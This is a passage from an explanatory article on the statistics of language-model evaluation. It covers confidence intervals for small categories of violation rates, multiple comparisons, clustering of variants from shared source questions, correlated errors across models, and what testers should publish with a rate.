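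Accuracy rose for every kind of bias in all three models when the researchers pooled the two halves. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three, and Llama 3.1 also got worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and disability.

Accuracy rose on the questions with enough information, by an average of 26.4 points for Mistral, and that gain outweighed the losses on ambiguous questions. This is not strictly Simpson's paradox, because only the ambiguous half moved against the total. Standardising the mix of questions would not change the result, since the mix was the same before and after training. Readers can see the loss only if the two halves are published separately.

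An average could also mislead a developer who is trying to reduce hidden defects. A model could become much more reliable when the premises change order but less reliable when the conclusion changes form, and its overall defect rate could still fall.

### Small categories

Separate rates are less precise than pooled ones, and some of the categories in published tables are tiny. Zhou and colleagues do not list the number of groups for each relation, but it can be worked out from the percentages. For the relation that renames a variable, the six violation rates take only three values, 31.82%, 36.36% and 40.91%, which are 7, 8 and 9 out of 22. The same reasoning gives 12, 15 and 42 groups for three other formula relations. Together with five relations of 200 groups each, these four relations add up to 1,091 groups, the published size of the formula category.

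A *95% confidence interval* comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent results, the *Wilson interval* is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Applied to some of the published violation rates, it gives:

| Model and change | Violations | Rate | 95% interval |
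|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, simplifying a part that is always true or always false | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20% |
| o4-mini, removing repetition | 1 of 12 | 8.3% | 1% to 35% |
| GPT-5.2, removing repetition | 3 of 12 | 25% | 9% to 53% |
| GPT-5.2, renaming a variable | 9 of 22 | 40.9% | 23% to 61% |
| o4-mini, adding "or" and a false statement | 47 of 200 | 23.5% | 18% to 30% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner, adding "or" and a false statement | 106 of 200 | 53% | 46% to 60% |

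GPT-5.2's rate for removing repetition is three times o4-mini's, but the difference amounts to two test groups. The true rate behind the 40.9% for renaming a variable could be below GPT-5.2's overall average of 26.8% or above 50%. The gap between the last two rows is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A simpler and more common interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which relies on the normal distribution. For 0 violations out of 15 it runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the model is certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such methods on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also failed on small samples. If a sample contains no violations, resampling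 from it can never produce one. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which both performed well at every sample size they tried.

Readers of a table with many small categories are also likely to look for the most striking cell. Six models form 15 pairs, and comparing every pair on 19 relations makes 285 comparisons. If no two models really differed, about 14 of these comparisons would still be significant at a 5% threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for this with methods such as Holm's. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the threshold divided by the number of comparisons, here 0.05/285, or about 0.0002, and then relaxes the requirement step by step. If the groups are independent, the difference between DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini on the false-statement relation easily passes. The difference between GPT-5.2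 and o4-mini on removing repetition is far from passing.

### Variants that share a source question

All these intervals assume that the test groups are independent, but groups made from the same source question are not. If a model gets a source question wrong, every variant it answers correctly breaks the relation. A question may also be so easy that the model gets every variant right.

Suppose a test has 40 source questions with five variants each, and the model breaks the relation in 40 of the 200 groups. If the violations are independent, the 20% violation rate has a margin of error of 5.5 points. If instead they all come from eight questions on which every variant fails, the other four variants of each question add no information. The test is then only as precise as one with 40 groups, and the margin is 12.4 points.

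Real tests usually fall between these extremes. If each source question has $V$ variants and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source, the *design effect* is

$$1 + (V-1)\rho.$$

The margin of error scales with the square root of the design effect, which is 1 in the first case above ($\rho = 0$) and 5 in the second ($\rho = 1$).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *clustered standard error*, which estimates the effect from the data. With $s_{i,c}$ for result $i$ from source $c$, $\bar s$ for the average and $n$ for the number of results, it is

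$$\sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)},$$

where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error. The added term is large when results from the same source tend to fall on the same side of the average.

Miller computed both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, is the closest of the three to a test with equivalent variants. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. The standard error tripled on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text.

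Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision a test loses when many questions share a source. Qiu tested a small mathematics model from Alibaba on questions from GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates for school mathematics problems in which details such as names and numbers vary. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, with ten problems each.

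Ordinary 95% intervals did not account for the correlation between problems from the same template, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation $\rho$ was about 0.74, so by the design effect formula, the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, so a tester with a limited budget gains far more from new source questions.

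The 0.74 does not carry over directly, because violations may cluster less strongly than right answers do and $\rho$ differs between models and benchmarks. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 2,673 groups came from at most 995 FOLIO questions, or about 2.7 groups per question. A $\rho$ of 0.3 would make the margins of error about 25% wider, and a $\rho$ of 0.74 would make them about 50% wider. FOLIO also pairs the same premises with several conclusions, as in the wild turkey example, so the number of separate sources is even smaller.

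### Resampling whole source questions

A tester can avoid estimating $\rho$ by using a bootstrap that draws source questions instead of test groups:

1. Draw 40 source questions at random from the original 40, allowing repeats.
2. Include all five variants of each question drawn, together with the model's answers.
3. Calculate the rate from these results.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

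If all the violations come from eight questions, some draws will contain only three or four of those questions and others will contain a dozen, so the interval runs from about 8% to 33%. Drawing the 200 groups individually would give about 15% to 26%, which is far too narrow. For a conditional rate, the tester has to recount both the lost answers and the correct source answers in each draw, because both vary.

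Kaplan uses this method for questions with six paraphrases each. However, it needs a reasonable number of templates or other sources. In Qiu's experiments, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. In another test, all 40 tasks came from a single software project. Resampling one project gives no information about how projects differ, and the intervals never contained the true score.

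Qiu corrects the ordinary interval by estimating $\rho$ from a pilot test or other models' earlier results, then widening the interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. With ten templates, this restored coverage for average accuracy to 93%, but coverage for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts reached only 76%. Hidden defect rates over several variants also depend on repeated successes or failures, so the correction may not work for them.

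### Six models are not six samples

The average violation rate for renamed symbols, 33.06%, is based on about 2,400 results from six models tested on the same 400 test groups. If all the results were independent, the margin of error would be 1.9 points. But if the models always failed on the same groups, adding five models to the first would add no information about the variants, and the margin would be 4.6 points.

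If the results of any two models have correlation $r$, then $m$ models carry as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.5$, six models count as 1.7, and even an unlimited number would count as only two.

There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models choosing wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time, but two related Meta models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models. Two of Zhou and colleagues' six models come from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek.

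A tester can account for shared errors by resampling the source questions and keeping all six models' answers to each question together. The resulting interval shows how much the average for these six models would vary with other questions. It does not cover how a seventh model would behave, because six models, some from the same developer, are too few to estimate that.

Shared questions make an average over models less precise, but they make a comparison between two models more precise. If both models find the same questions hard, the effect of an unusually hard set cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

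$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

For Claude and o4-mini, a correlation of 0.5 between their results would reduce the margin of error on their difference from 2.0 to about 1.4 points. Claude's lead of 1.2 points would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.65, and the shared source questions could widen the margin. We can't tell from the published rates whether the lead is significant, because the calculation requires each model's result on each group.

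*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommends fitting an explicit statistical model to benchmark results. For a test with equivalent variants, such a model could give each language model, each kind of rewrite and each source question its own effect on the odds of a violation, and estimate how much of the variation comes from each. The statistical model needs an extra term for each combination of language model and rewrite to capture patterns like the one between Claude and o4-mini. Without these terms, it would assume that each kind of rewrite has the same effect on every language model's odds of a violation.

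### What to publish with a rate

A reader can redo most of these calculations if the tester publishes the following:

| Information | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of source questions, variants and test groups | Judge how much independent evidence there is |
| The counts above and below the line in every rate | Switch between the hidden defect rate and its conditional form, and calculate intervals |
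| Separate results for each model and each kind of variant, with group sizes | Apply other weights and find small categories |
| The weights in each average, and the reason for them | See whether the sampling plan decided the ranking |
| Conditional rates on shared right answers or with a fixed mix | Compare models of different accuracy |
| The interval method and the unit of resampling | Check whether the interval allows for shared source questions |
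| When the tester chose the categories, and how many comparisons they made | Discount results picked after the fact |
| Each model's answer to each question, in a data file | Compare models pair by pair and test new categories |
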